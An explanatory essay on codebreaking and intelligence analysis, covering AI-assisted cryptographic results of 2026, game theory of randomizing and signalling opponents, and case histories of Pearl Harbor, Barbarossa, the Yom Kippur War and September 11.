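*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) described two attacks that Anthropic researchers had developed with the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which is a method of proving that a message is genuine. HAWK was a candidate in a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and had survived two years of expert review. Earlier researchers had shown that finding a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's underlying mathematics would permit an attack, and Claude found one. The whole process took about 60 hours and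 cost roughly $100,000.

The attack reduces the expected work of recovering a key for the small version, HAWK-256, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the original level of security, but it would also remove much of HAWK's appeal, which was its efficiency. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and the attack does not work on the other candidates.

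The other attack was on a weakened form of AES. The 128-bit version scrambles its input in ten rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to gauge its margin of safety. Claude made the best attack of its type on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster. The attacker would still need the victim to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so even seven rounds are safe in practice, and the attack does not work on the full ten.

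Claude's first attempts to attack AES ended with messages that there was nothing easy to find. It made progress after a researcher repeatedly insisted on a new attack, without suggesting what it might be. Claude's initial view resembles the fixed expectations that Schelling complained about, and here encouragement was enough to overcome it.

Anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it and seeing whether it recovers a key. The AES attack requires far too much computation to run, and two Anthropic researchers spent nearly a month satisfying themselves that the method, which Claude had found in a week, was correct. Most judgments about an enemy's plans are even harder to check, because no key makes all the evidence readable at once. Success at codebreaking is therefore weak evidence that an AI system would be equally good at reading intentions.

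### The October refutation

In October 2026, AI systems overturned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of the main assumptions about which computations are slow. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced it in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis held that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

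The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explained what had changed in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). OpenAI published an algorithm whose running time, apart from a much smaller factor, is

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, so the hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reached the same conclusion. An internal Claude model found the paper's core algorithm on October 16 without human input. Both companies produced versions of their proofs that a computer can check.

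Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used OpenAI's own parameters to calculate how large an input must be before the algorithm does anything cleverer than trying every possibility. The version that achieves the bound above still tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so no computer could store a problem large enough to benefit.

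Codebreakers can write the search for a cipher's key as a 3-SAT problem, so a practical improvement would have mattered to them. Fortnow predicted in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm would ever beat the methods in existing 3-SAT software. The refutation removed a reason to believe that many other problems are hard, but it did not show that they are easy. It also gives nothing new for some famous problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

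### The December weaknesses

The discoveries announced in December have more immediate consequences. On December 2, the US National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models.

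The statement did not name the algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods, so outsiders cannot judge how close the weaknesses are to a usable attack. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed. In a post quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), he advised people to assume that the warning covered anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two older families of public-key cryptography.

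According to Anthropic and OpenAI, the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Separate Anthropic results do concern that mathematics. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) describes quantum algorithms for problems related to three NIST schemes, ML-KEM, ML-DSA and FN-DSA. The algorithms have an advantage only when a quantity called the degree is extremely large, and the schemes use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024. All three schemes remain unbroken, although Ryan thinks cryptographers should reassess their strength.

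Switching to a new cipher protects only future messages. The NSA warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that American and British authorities aim to finish upgrading by the start of 2031, while the two AI companies now plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. Anything an adversary copies before a system is upgraded stays secret only until someone finds a good enough shortcut for breaking the old cipher, whereas a message encrypted with a properly used one-time pad stays secret indefinitely.

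### Geist's complexity argument

Some military planners expect computers to uncover hidden forces as codebreakers uncover hidden messages. In 1996 the chief of staff of the US Air Force predicted that it would become possible to find and target anything that moves on the earth's surface. More recently, some analysts have worried that AI could locate the mobile missiles and submarines that nuclear powers rely on to survive a first strike.

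Edward Geist argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that computers cannot be relied on to provide such a complete picture. Lin (2025), in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, sets out Geist's two reasons. One is that faulty sensors or enemy disinformation may make the data wrong. Analysts then need a theory of which data to discount, and they cannot get it from the same doubtful data.

Geist's other reason is computational complexity. Many different battlefield situations could have produced the same sensor readings. Further readings rule some of them out, but they also add constraints that the computer must satisfy together. The work can grow faster than any likely supply of computing power, and an answer is useless if it arrives after the missiles have moved.

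Suppose, for example, that a radar detects 20 trucks on each of two passes. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to pair the sightings, yet a fast algorithm can find the best one. A third pass raises the number of possible matches to about 6 × 10³⁶, and no known algorithm for finding the best match across three passes stays fast in every case as the number of trucks grows.

Lin, who admires the book, adds two qualifications. Proofs of this kind concern the worst case, and a commander may face only easier ones. For example, trucks keep mostly to roads and have a top speed, which eliminates most of the matches. The computer may also find an approximate answer with far less computation than the best one requires, sometimes with a guaranteed limit on the error. Both possibilities depend on assumptions about the battlefield, and an enemy has an incentive to make those assumptions false.

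An approximation's usefulness depends on its purpose. Finding 95 of an enemy's 100 mobile missile launchers would be a great success in a conventional war, but it might be a disaster for a government hoping to destroy every launcher before any could fire.

The October refutation weakens Geist's argument less than it might seem to. It disproves the strongest common assumption about how slow 3-SAT must be, but it doesn't speed up any computation an army could run. It also doesn't settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow points out that the answer might not matter in practice. An algorithm could be fast by the formal definition and still too slow to use, or existing software could handle the cases people care about even if no formally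 fast algorithm exists.

That second possibility is a problem for Geist, because even a proof that P and NP differ would not show that real battlefields are among the hard cases. Complexity theory gives a reason to doubt promises of a complete picture, but only tests on realistic data can show how good a picture computers can provide.

Geist's point about unreliable data is stronger, because a faster computer does not help when two arrangements of forces produce the same readings. A country that wants to protect its missile launchers can try to make the readings match by building decoys and testing them against its own sensors. Geist expects AI to be most useful to the side doing the concealing.

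### What encryption leaves visible

Even a perfect cipher does not by itself hide who is communicating, when, or how much. Listening stations can locate a radio transmitter by comparing the direction of its signal from several places. A transmitter that regularly exchanges messages with four others may be their headquarters. The radio network in the previous section was busier before an attack than in peacetime, and that increase would provide just as much warning if its operators enciphered every message with a one-time pad.

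Codebreakers call the study of such patterns traffic analysis. It is better at showing that something is about to happen than at showing what will happen, since a surge of messages may precede either an exercise or an offensive.

Concealers can disguise the pattern by sending dummy messages, but they need a lot of them. If a network carries 1,000 messages on a normal day and 3,000 before an offensive, keeping the volume constant takes 2,000 dummy messages every normal day, perhaps for years. Radio silence takes less effort, but a busy network that suddenly goes quiet may also attract attention.

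## Game theory of opponents who randomize or imitate

A cipher protects a decision that someone has already made. An attacker can also protect the choice of target by making it at random at the last moment. Until then, the target is a mystery in Nye's sense, and a spy with access to every document could not learn it. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, shows how much protection this gives.

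### An attack on one of two targets

Suppose an attacker can strike one of two targets, worth 3 and 1 to both sides, and the defender can guard only one. A guarded target yields the attacker nothing. The table gives the defender's loss.

| | Defender guards the richer target | Defender guards the poorer target |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker strikes the richer target | 0 | 3 |
| Attacker strikes the poorer target | 1 | 0 |

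If the attacker's choice is predictable, the defender will guard that target and lose nothing. The attacker does better with a mixed strategy, which means choosing among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Let p be the probability of striking the richer target. The defender's expected loss is 1 − p when guarding the richer target and 3p when guarding the poorer one. A defender who knows p will pick the smaller loss, so the attacker's best choice is to make the two equal:

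1 − p = 3p, which gives p = 1/4 and an expected loss of 0.75.

The defender can likewise hold the expected loss to 0.75, wherever the attacker strikes, by guarding the richer target with probability 3/4. These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. The attacker usually strikes the poorer target because the defender usually guards the richer one.

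Suppose a spy brings the defender the attacker's plan, including the 1/4 probability of attacking the richer target, but not the outcome of the random draw. Guarding the richer target leaves a 3/4 chance of losing 1, and guarding the poorer target leaves a 1/4 chance of losing 3. The expected loss is 0.75 either way, so knowing the plan doesn't help the defender. An analyst with a complete psychological profile of the attacker could do no better. But learning the outcome of the draw would cut the loss to zero.

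Randomizing protects an attacker only if the attacker uses the right probability. If an attacker strikes the richer target half the time, and the defender knows this and always guards that target, the attacker's expected payoff is only 0.5.

### Where the protection fails

After the attacker randomly chooses a target, preparations for the attack may reveal it. Suppose the defender sees troop movements that point to the true target 80 percent of the time. By guarding the target they point to, the defender cuts the expected loss from 0.75 to 0.30. An attacker who knows about the leak can adjust by striking the richer target 4/7 of the time, but this raises the expected loss only to about 0.43. The attacker can leave less to observe by choosing at the last moment, but then has to prepare for both attacks.

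Some actions leave little to randomize. A landing needs suitable beaches, tides and air cover, which may leave only one practical place and a few possible days. A government can choose a missile base's location at random, but this does not hide that it has missiles. Leaders may also be unwilling to let chance decide where thousands of soldiers will fight. If they repeat the random draw whenever they dislike the result, they are no longer using the probabilities they calculated.

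### How well people randomize

People who try to choose at random without dice tend to fall into patterns. In the early 1950s Claude Shannon built a machine to exploit this in matching pennies, a game in which two players secretly choose heads or tails and one of them wins if the choices match. *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) reconstructs it in software. The machine distinguished eight situations, based on whether the opponent had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether they had switched or repeated their choice between them. If the opponent had reacted the same way the last two times a situation arose, the machine predicted the same reaction again. Otherwise it chose at random.

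Anyone who chose by tossing a coin would break even against this machine in the long run. Breazu and colleagues report that such machines usually beat people, but they published no scores for human players because the results varied too much from person to person. In a contest between machines, Shannon's beat a larger one, built by his colleague David Hagelbarger, by about 55 to 45 over several thousand games. The software versions averaged 55.8 to 44.2 in games of 100 rounds.

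Professional athletes have more practice and stronger incentives. A tennis player who serves unpredictably should win equally often on each side, since otherwise the player could win more by serving more often to the better side. Mark Walker and John Wooders tested this in 2001 on about 3,000 serves from ten men's championship matches. The win rates fitted the theory, but the players switched sides too often for their choices to be random.

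Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, repeated the test with nearly 500,000 serves. Men's win rates again fitted the equilibrium prediction closely. Women's fitted less well, except when the receiver was highly ranked. Both switched direction too often to be random. After a serve to the right, a man who splits his serves evenly overall goes right again only 41.8 percent of the time, and a woman 34.1 percent. A receiver who always expected a switch would be right about 58 percent of the time against the man and 66 percent against the woman. Higher-ranked men were less predictable. Some of the switching may be sensible, because a receiver may find it easier to return a serve that lands where the last one did.

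Penalty kicks look more random. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, studied 1,417 kicks, focusing on 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers who had each taken part in at least 30. Scoring rates differed significantly between sides for only two kickers, about as many as chance would produce, and players' choices did not depend on their earlier ones. Gauriot and colleagues object that he treated each player's kicks as a single repeated game, although the opponent usually changed from one kick to the next.

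In *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, Kovash and Levitt found mistakes in more than three million baseball pitches and 125,000 American football plays. Pitchers threw too many fastballs, football teams passed too rarely, and both switched between options too often. They estimate that correcting these errors could win a baseball team up to two more games a year.

Similar habits in the attacker would help a defender in the two-target game, but only modestly. Suppose the attacker strikes the richer target a quarter of the time overall, but only 15 percent of the time just after having struck it. A defender who knows this can reduce the average loss from 0.75 to 0.65. But discovering the habit takes a long record of attacks. Submarines or guerrillas may attack often enough to provide one, but a government may launch only one surprise invasion in a generation.

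### Language models

Language models choose their words partly at random, but the eight tested in *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) failed to randomize as instructed. Each was told to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. When that probability was 45 percent, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2 of 100 separate trials. All eight models switched abruptly from almost never to almost always answering "1" as the stated probability passed 50 percent. In a version of matching pennies, the models worked out the right probabilities but failed to follow them.

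The training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant may be part of the cause. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), models without that training did better at games such as rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knew their move probabilities.

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six newer language models on a game in which raising a player's own prize for one action should not change how often that player chooses it. In equilibrium, the player still chooses it half the time because the opponent adjusts instead. When the prize was eight times the base amount, the models chose that action in 95 to 99.7 percent of trials. In an earlier experiment, people chose it 96 percent of the time.

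Showing the models their previous choices made their sequences too regular. When asked for an even split, Gemma 4 produced exactly five of each action in all 48 of its ten-choice sequences, whereas a fair coin would do so in about 12 of the 48.

A random-number tool largely solved the problem when Foster told the models which probabilities to use. When the models had to choose their own strategy, four of the six remained exploitable, and an opponent who had studied their choices could earn about 4 to 14 percent more than the equilibrium payoff. Gemma 4, for example, used the tool in only 7 percent of decisions when its prize was large. The other two, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, used it in most decisions and were not measurably exploitable.

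If an army let a commercial model choose its targets, its enemy might buy access to the same model and query it thousands of times. The enemy would then have the long record of choices that real attacks rarely provide.

### Patrols at Los Angeles airport

Defenders can randomize too, and police at Los Angeles International Airport have done so since 2007. Milind Tambe's research group at the University of Southern California wrote ARMOR, a program that schedules vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport and dog patrols in its terminals. The police estimate how much harm an attack on each target would do, and the program calculates how often to protect each one, then draws a schedule at random.

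ARMOR assumes that attackers will watch the patrols before choosing a target, so here the attacker is the analyst. In the two-target game, a defender could announce that guards will protect the richer target three days in four. The attacker would still expect 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 from striking the richer target and 1 × 3/4 = 0.75 from striking the poorer one. Watching for a year would not help an attacker who could not see the day's schedule before committing to a target. Attacks on airports are too rare to show how many the patrols have deterred.

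### Messages that anyone can send

A concealer can also copy the behavior of someone harmless. A government planning an invasion can announce a military exercise. If a peaceful government would be just as likely to announce one, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the announcement provides no evidence about whether an invasion is planned.

A message is cheap talk if sending it does not itself lower the sender's payoff or bind the sender to anything. *Deceived while Rational?* (Crawford 2019) explains why cheap talk should be useless between players with completely opposed interests. If the message were informative, the receiver would use it to gain at the sender's expense, so the sender would do better to make it uninformative. Senders who share some of the receiver's interests can reveal more, though they still have a reason to be vague.

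Actual people are less consistent. Crawford describes an experiment in which a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and reported any number in that range to a receiver, who then chose a number. The receiver did best by choosing the true number, while the sender wanted a higher choice. When the sender wanted the choice to be two higher, theory predicted that reports would be meaningless and receivers would ignore them. But senders exaggerated while still tending to report higher numbers when the true number was higher, and receivers believed them more than they should have. A better analyst could have profited by discounting the reports correctly.

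Even a record of honesty may not show that someone can be trusted. In a 1985 model by Joel Sobel, which Crawford summarizes, an enemy tells the truth until there is a sufficiently important opportunity to lie. Since a friend would also report accurately on small matters, a hundred accurate reports on such matters need not make the next important one more credible.

### Signals that are costly to imitate

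An action can reveal more than a message if a hostile government would lose more by taking it than a peaceful one would. Suppose either kind of government gains 5 from being trusted. By scrapping half its army's bridging equipment, a peaceful government loses 2 and a hostile one loses 10, because the hostile government needs the equipment to cross a border river. Even if scrapping it earns trust, the peaceful government ends up 3 better off and the hostile one 5 worse off, so only a peaceful government does it.

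A large sacrifice does not by itself reveal whether a government is hostile. If holding a peace conference lowers either government's payoff by 4, both will hold one and the analyst learns nothing. Scrapping equipment also fails as a signal if deception is valuable enough. If being trusted were worth 12 to the hostile government because it would allow a surprise attack, that government would scrap the equipment and attack with what was left.

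The analyst rarely knows these costs exactly. If 90 percent of peaceful governments and 20 percent of hostile ones would scrap the equipment, a peaceful government is 4.5 times as likely as a hostile one to scrap it. An analyst who started from even odds and saw the equipment scrapped would then put the probability that the government is peaceful at about 82 percent.

To warn of an attack, an analyst needs to find actions that a peaceful government would consider too harmful to take, such as keeping reservists away from the harvest for two months. A government that is bluffing to win concessions might still take them, so the same action can be strong evidence that a mobilization is not an exercise but weak evidence that it is not a bluff.

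### Crawford's model of lying

If enemies should ignore each other's cheap talk, why does deception ever work? Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, starts from the 1944 invasion of France, when the Allies pretended to threaten Calais and landed in Normandy. He asks why the Germans believed an enemy's message, and why the Allies, if they expected to be believed, didn't pretend to threaten Normandy and take Calais, the better prize.

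His answer is that some players reason only a few steps ahead. The simplest defenders believe what they hear. A slightly cleverer attacker announces Normandy and attacks Calais, while one who expects disbelief announces Calais and attacks there. Both attack Calais, the more valuable target, because they expect to fool the defender. Sophisticated players know how common each type is and choose their best response.

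The two-target game can illustrate this, with Calais worth 3 and Normandy worth 1. Suppose that of every 100 attackers, 25 announce Calais and attack it, 15 announce Normandy and attack Calais, and 60 are sophisticated. Of every 100 defenders, 25 believe the announcement, 15 assume the opposite, and 60 are sophisticated. In equilibrium, the sophisticated attackers announce Calais and attack Normandy. The defenders then fare as follows:

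| Defender | Guards after hearing "Calais" | Guards after hearing "Normandy" | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | Calais | Normandy | 1.05 |
| Disbeliever | Normandy | Calais | 0.75 |
| Sophisticated | Calais | Calais | 0.60 |

A sophisticated defender who hears "Calais" correctly puts the probability of an attack on Normandy at 60/85, or 71 percent. The defender is still right to guard Calais, because losing it would be three times as bad as losing Normandy, so a landing in Normandy succeeds even though the defender was not fooled. A sophisticated attacker expects a payoff of 0.85 from announcing Calais and attacking Normandy, but only 0.75 from announcing Normandy and attacking Calais, since sophisticated defenders guard Calais whatever they hear.

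The sophisticated defender's advantage comes from attackers who reason less well. In Crawford's analysis, if sophisticated players are common enough on both sides, the result is the same as if nobody had sent a message. The expected loss is then 0.75 again, and better reasoning cannot reduce it.

The advantage also depends on knowing how common each type of attacker is, which intelligence agencies must estimate. A defender who overestimated the share of sophisticated attackers might guard Normandy after hearing "Calais" and do no better than the disbeliever. Crawford gives an example from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. The general Kongming lights campfires on the road where he is waiting in ambush. His fleeing enemy, Cao Cao, assumes the fires are a trick to drive him onto the other road and walks into the ambush.

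## Case histories of four surprise attacks

Most arguments about intelligence failure come from four attacks: the German invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941, the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor that December, the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in October 1973, and al Qaeda's attacks on the United States on September 11, 2001. In each case, analysts had to determine whether an attack was coming, where, and when, and they had much better evidence on some of these questions than on others.

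### Pearl Harbor

By late 1941 American codebreakers could read Japan's main diplomatic cipher, which they called Purple. Parker (1994), in *Pearl Harbor Revisited*, reports that about ten officials in Washington received the translations, including the secretaries of state, war and the navy. The commanders in Hawaii could not decode the messages and received only general warnings, partly because Washington wanted to protect the source.

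The translations showed that war was close, but they contained nothing about the movements of the Japanese fleet. That information was in naval messages, many of which American stations had intercepted, but codebreakers could not yet read the main naval code, JN-25. Two thirds of the Navy's officer cryptanalysts were in Washington, where diplomatic messages took up much of their time. Parker's appendix, *Naval Messages Intercepted between 5 September and 4 December 1941*, contains 72 messages that nobody decoded until after the war. Superior inference might have helped most here, because the Americans already had the encrypted messages, and a far better codebreaker could have learned more about the fleet from them without any new interception.

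One diplomatic message did point to Pearl Harbor. In late September Tokyo told its consul in Honolulu to divide the harbor into five areas and report which ships were in each. Army translators in Washington had read this "bomb plot" message by early October, but nobody sent it to Hawaii. Officials could explain it as a way to shorten the consul's reports or as preparation for sabotage, and Japanese consuls were also reporting on ships at Manila, Panama and the West Coast. On December 2 Tokyo asked for daily reports and whether the warships had anti-mine nets. This message was more alarming, but a copy released by the NSA shows that the translators did not receive it until December 23, after the attack.

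OLLI at George Mason University's *Pearl Harbor Warnings* reproduces the message that the Navy sent its Pacific commanders on November 27. It told them to treat the message as a war warning and to expect an aggressive move within days, probably a landing in the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula or Borneo. The list omitted Hawaii but was reasonable, since Japan attacked the first three places within hours of Pearl Harbor. Hawaii's Army garrison had also gone on full alert in June 1940, and the Navy had warned of possible hostilities in October 1941, when Japan's government fell. No attack followed either time.

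The last piece of evidence arrived on the morning of the attack, when codebreakers read an instruction to Japan's ambassador to deliver a final message at 1 p.m. Washington time. That was 7:30 a.m. in Hawaii and the middle of the night in the Philippines. Some officers there in Washington noticed this, but the Army's last warning reached the commanders in Hawaii after the bombing.

### A Bayesian reconstruction

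Blum and Paté-Cornell tried to calculate what probabilities an analyst reasoning consistently would have drawn from the evidence available before the attack on Pearl Harbor. They considered six possible targets for the Japanese carriers and drew their starting probabilities from documents of the period. Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor is, began at 6.2 percent and Manila Bay in the Philippines at 55.3 percent. The breakdown of negotiations and a report that two Japanese task forces were forming raised these to 9.5 and 85.5 percent.

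The model then tracked the carriers across a map of the Pacific in half-day steps, starting at the Japanese port where radio analysts had placed them on November 26. Beginning the next day, American listening stations heard nothing from them. Blum and Paté-Cornell assumed that a working station would hear nothing in 80 percent of periods if the carriers were in home waters or on the open ocean, 50 percent if they were near a likely target, and 20 percent if they were near China or Japan's island bases in the central Pacific.

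Naval intelligence took the silence to mean that the carriers were still at home. Under the model's assumptions, silence is equally likely whether the carriers are at home or crossing the open ocean, so it cannot distinguish between the two. Silence is less likely if they are in the busier waters to the south, so each silent day made an attack on Manila slightly less likely and one on Oahu slightly more likely. The effect was small, and on December 6 the model's estimate of the chance of an attack on Oahu within seven days was only 2.5 percent.

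The model nevertheless recommends an alert for Oahu on December 2, when the probability was too small to show on the graph. It does so because Blum and Paté-Cornell assumed an attack without warning would be 100,000 times as bad as an alert, so by the threshold rule given earlier, a chance of about 1 in 100,000 is enough. They found no record of how officials weighed these harms and chose the figures themselves. At that ratio, Hawaii should have been on alert in almost any tense week, so the recommendation is weak evidence that anyone could have foreseen this particular attack.

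The probabilities are more informative, but they depend on what officials of the time believed. The model cannot show that those beliefs were wrong, and it leaves out the bomb-plot message. If Tokyo was three times as likely to send that message when planning to attack Oahu as when planning to attack somewhere else, the probability of an attack on Oahu rises from 9.5 percent to about 24 percent, and Manila Bay remains the more likely target at about 72 percent. For Oahu to reach even odds, the message would have to be about 9.5 times as likely.

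The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* quotes a congressional inquiry, which concluded that with more imagination someone should have identified Pearl Harbor as "a likely point of Japanese attack". The reconstruction supports a weaker claim, that a better analyst without the naval code could have known war would begin within days and could have called Pearl Harbor a serious possibility, though not the most likely target. That might have justified more air patrols.

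### Barbarossa

Stalin had far more direct evidence. In *Codeword BARBAROSSA* (1973), the historian Barton Whaley catalogued more than 80 warnings of the German invasion of June 22, 1941. They came from the British and American governments, from informants inside the German air and economics ministries, and from Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy with friends in the German embassy in Tokyo. Soviet intelligence was also counting the German divisions as they arrived at the border.

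Whaley argued that German deception, rather than noise, misled Stalin by giving him a clear but mistaken idea of what would happen. Germany spread stories that its troops in the east were training to invade Britain, resting beyond the range of British bombers, or guarding against a Soviet attack. Another rumor was that Hitler would use the troops to back an ultimatum, perhaps demanding grain or control of Ukraine. This story was the most useful to the Germans because it accounted for almost everything a spy could see. It also implied that Stalin would have time to negotiate.

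Soviet archives, which began to open in the 1990s, show that many of the warnings reached Stalin. Gabriel Gorodetsky's *Grand Delusion* (1999) and David Murphy's *What Stalin Knew* (2005) draw on these archives. In March 1941 the head of military intelligence, Filipp Golikov, described possible German invasion plans in some detail, but concluded that Germany would attack only after defeating Britain or making peace with it, and that talk of war that spring was probably British or German disinformation. Stalin had had several of Golikov's predecessors shot, so Golikov had good reason to agree with him. In mid-June the source in the air ministry reported that preparations were complete and the attack could come at any time. Stalin replied with an obscenity and called the source a "disinformer".

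A better analyst would have had trouble choosing between an invasion and an ultimatum in April, because both required roughly the same build-up. Hitler also postponed the invasion from mid-May, which made accurate warnings look false. By mid-June the two explanations were easier to tell apart. Germany still hadn't made the demand that an ultimatum required, even though the summer was passing, and informants with access to German plans were describing an attack. An analyst could reasonably have thought invasion within a week or two more likely than not. The direction of the attack was harder to predict, and Soviet planners expected the main blow in Ukraine when it actually fell farther north, on the road to Minsk and Moscow.

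An unsure analyst might still have advised putting the army on alert, which would also have helped against an ultimatum. But Gorodetsky emphasizes Stalin's fear that visible preparations would provoke the war he was trying to avoid, or that Britain was trying to trick him into it. Stalin thus overestimated the harm a false alarm would do and underestimated the chance of an attack. He approved a warning to the border districts late on June 21, but many units were already under fire when it arrived.

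### The Yom Kippur War

Israel's error in 1973 began with good intelligence. Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of Egypt's former president Nasser, was spying for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. His documents helped convince Israeli military intelligence that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles able to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis later called this belief "the conception". It matched Egyptian policy until the autumn of 1972, when President Anwar Sadat decided to fight a limited war with the weapons he had.

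In the spring of 1973 Marwan and other sources warned of an attack in May. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought it unlikely. The chief of staff, David Elazar, took precautions anyway, which cost tens of millions of Israeli pounds, and no attack came. Historians disagree about whether Sadat had intended one. The episode strengthened Zeira's position and made another expensive alert harder to justify.

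In early October, Egypt moved large forces to the Suez Canal and announced an exercise. Syria massed troops opposite the Golan Heights. Israeli analysts attributed the Syrian build-up to fear of an Israeli strike, since Israel had shot down about a dozen Syrian aircraft in September. Each explanation was plausible, but together they required two unrelated causes for simultaneous build-ups on Israel's two main fronts, whereas a joint attack explained both. Benjamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer in Israel's Southern Command, wrote on October 1 that the exercise might be cover for war, but his superior did not pass the paper on.

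On October 4 and 5 the Soviet Union hurriedly flew its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria. Neither an exercise nor Syrian nervousness explained this well. If such an evacuation was 30 times as likely before a war as otherwise, an analyst should have raised a 10 percent estimate of the chance of war to about 77 percent, or a 2 percent estimate to about 38 percent. Even the lower figure would have justified mobilizing, but Zeira was still calling war improbable on October 5.

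He had also refused to switch on a set of secret listening devices connected to Egyptian communications, because using them risked their discovery. According to Uri Bar-Joseph's *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005), Elazar believed the devices were working and was reassured by the lack of alarming reports. In Blum and Paté-Cornell's model, silence from a station that is not functioning provides no information. Elazar's inference was sensible given what he had been led to believe, and a better reasoner with the same false belief would have been just as reassured.

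Marwan met the head of the Mossad in London on the night of October 5 and told him that war would begin the next day, around sunset. Israel's leaders had the news before dawn, and the attack came at about 2 p.m. Israeli plans had assumed at least two days' notice. In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) uses the war to argue that planners should not count on an unmistakable signal. Here a better analyst could probably have provided the missing day or two of warning, because the locations were obvious and the main obstacle was an outdated belief.

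### September 11

In the summer of 2001 American officials already believed that al Qaeda meant to attack. On July 5 the CIA told the attorney general that a significant strike was imminent, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 10*. But most reports that specified a place pointed overseas. The president's briefing of August 6, reprinted in War on the Rocks' *'Bin Ladin Determined To Strike'* (2021), did concern the United States. It was largely a history of al Qaeda's ambitions there, and it mentioned hijacking but gave no date, target or names.

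More specific clues were elsewhere. *Spying Blind* (Zegart, 2007) describes how the CIA watched al Qaeda members meet in Malaysia in January 2000. The agency learned the full name and passport number of one of them, Khalid al-Mihdhar, and that he had an American visa, but it did not put him on the State Department's watch list until August 23, 2001. By then he had been living in the United States under his real name. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote a memo warning that Osama bin Laden might be sending terrorists to American flight schools. In August agents in Minneapolis arrested a flight student, Zacarias Moussaoui, whom they suspected of planning an attack with an airliner, but FBI headquarters refused to seek a warrant to search his computer.

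By late August one section of FBI headquarters had information on all three matters, but apparently nobody there considered them together. Headquarters also barred a criminal investigator in New York from joining the search for Mihdhar, citing rules that separated criminal from intelligence work.

A better analyst who had seen all of this could have suspected a plot inside the United States involving airliners. None of it revealed the date or the buildings, and Moussaoui's arrest alone also fit an ordinary hijacking. The suspicion would mainly have helped show where to look next. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight — and Hindsight* similarly argues that if the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had analyzed how terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, it would have seen that they needed a suicide pilot able to fly a large jet. It could then have asked other agencies to report suspicious flight students,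 and the Phoenix memo and Moussaoui's arrest would have answered that request.

### Noise, beliefs and organization

Wohlstetter's explanation, that noise obscured the signals, fits September 11 well. It fits Pearl Harbor only partly, because much of the best evidence was still in code, and it doesn't explain why Stalin rejected specific warnings from well-placed informants.

Betts mainly blames leaders, and Stalin is the clearest example. Bar-Joseph also emphasizes beliefs, but in his account of 1973 the most stubborn believer was Zeira, the chief analyst. A brilliant analyst in Golikov's job would probably have been shot, but a different person in Zeira's job might have changed Israel's decision.

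Zegart attributes September 11 to the way the CIA and FBI worked. By her count, official and private studies made 340 recommendations for reforming intelligence agencies between 1991 and 2001, and the government fully carried out 35. On the day of the attacks, only 6 percent of FBI staff worked on counterterrorism. Her evidence shows that the agencies were badly prepared, but she concedes that nobody can know whether better ones would have prevented the attacks. Erik Dahl, a political scientist and former naval intelligence officer, raises a difficulty for this explanation in the Belfer Center's *Preventing Terrorist Attacks*. In 1993 the FBI failed to stop the first attack on the World Trade Center, and a few months later it stopped a plot to bomb several New York landmarks. Its organization had hardly changed, but officials were now ready to listen and it had an informant among the plotters.

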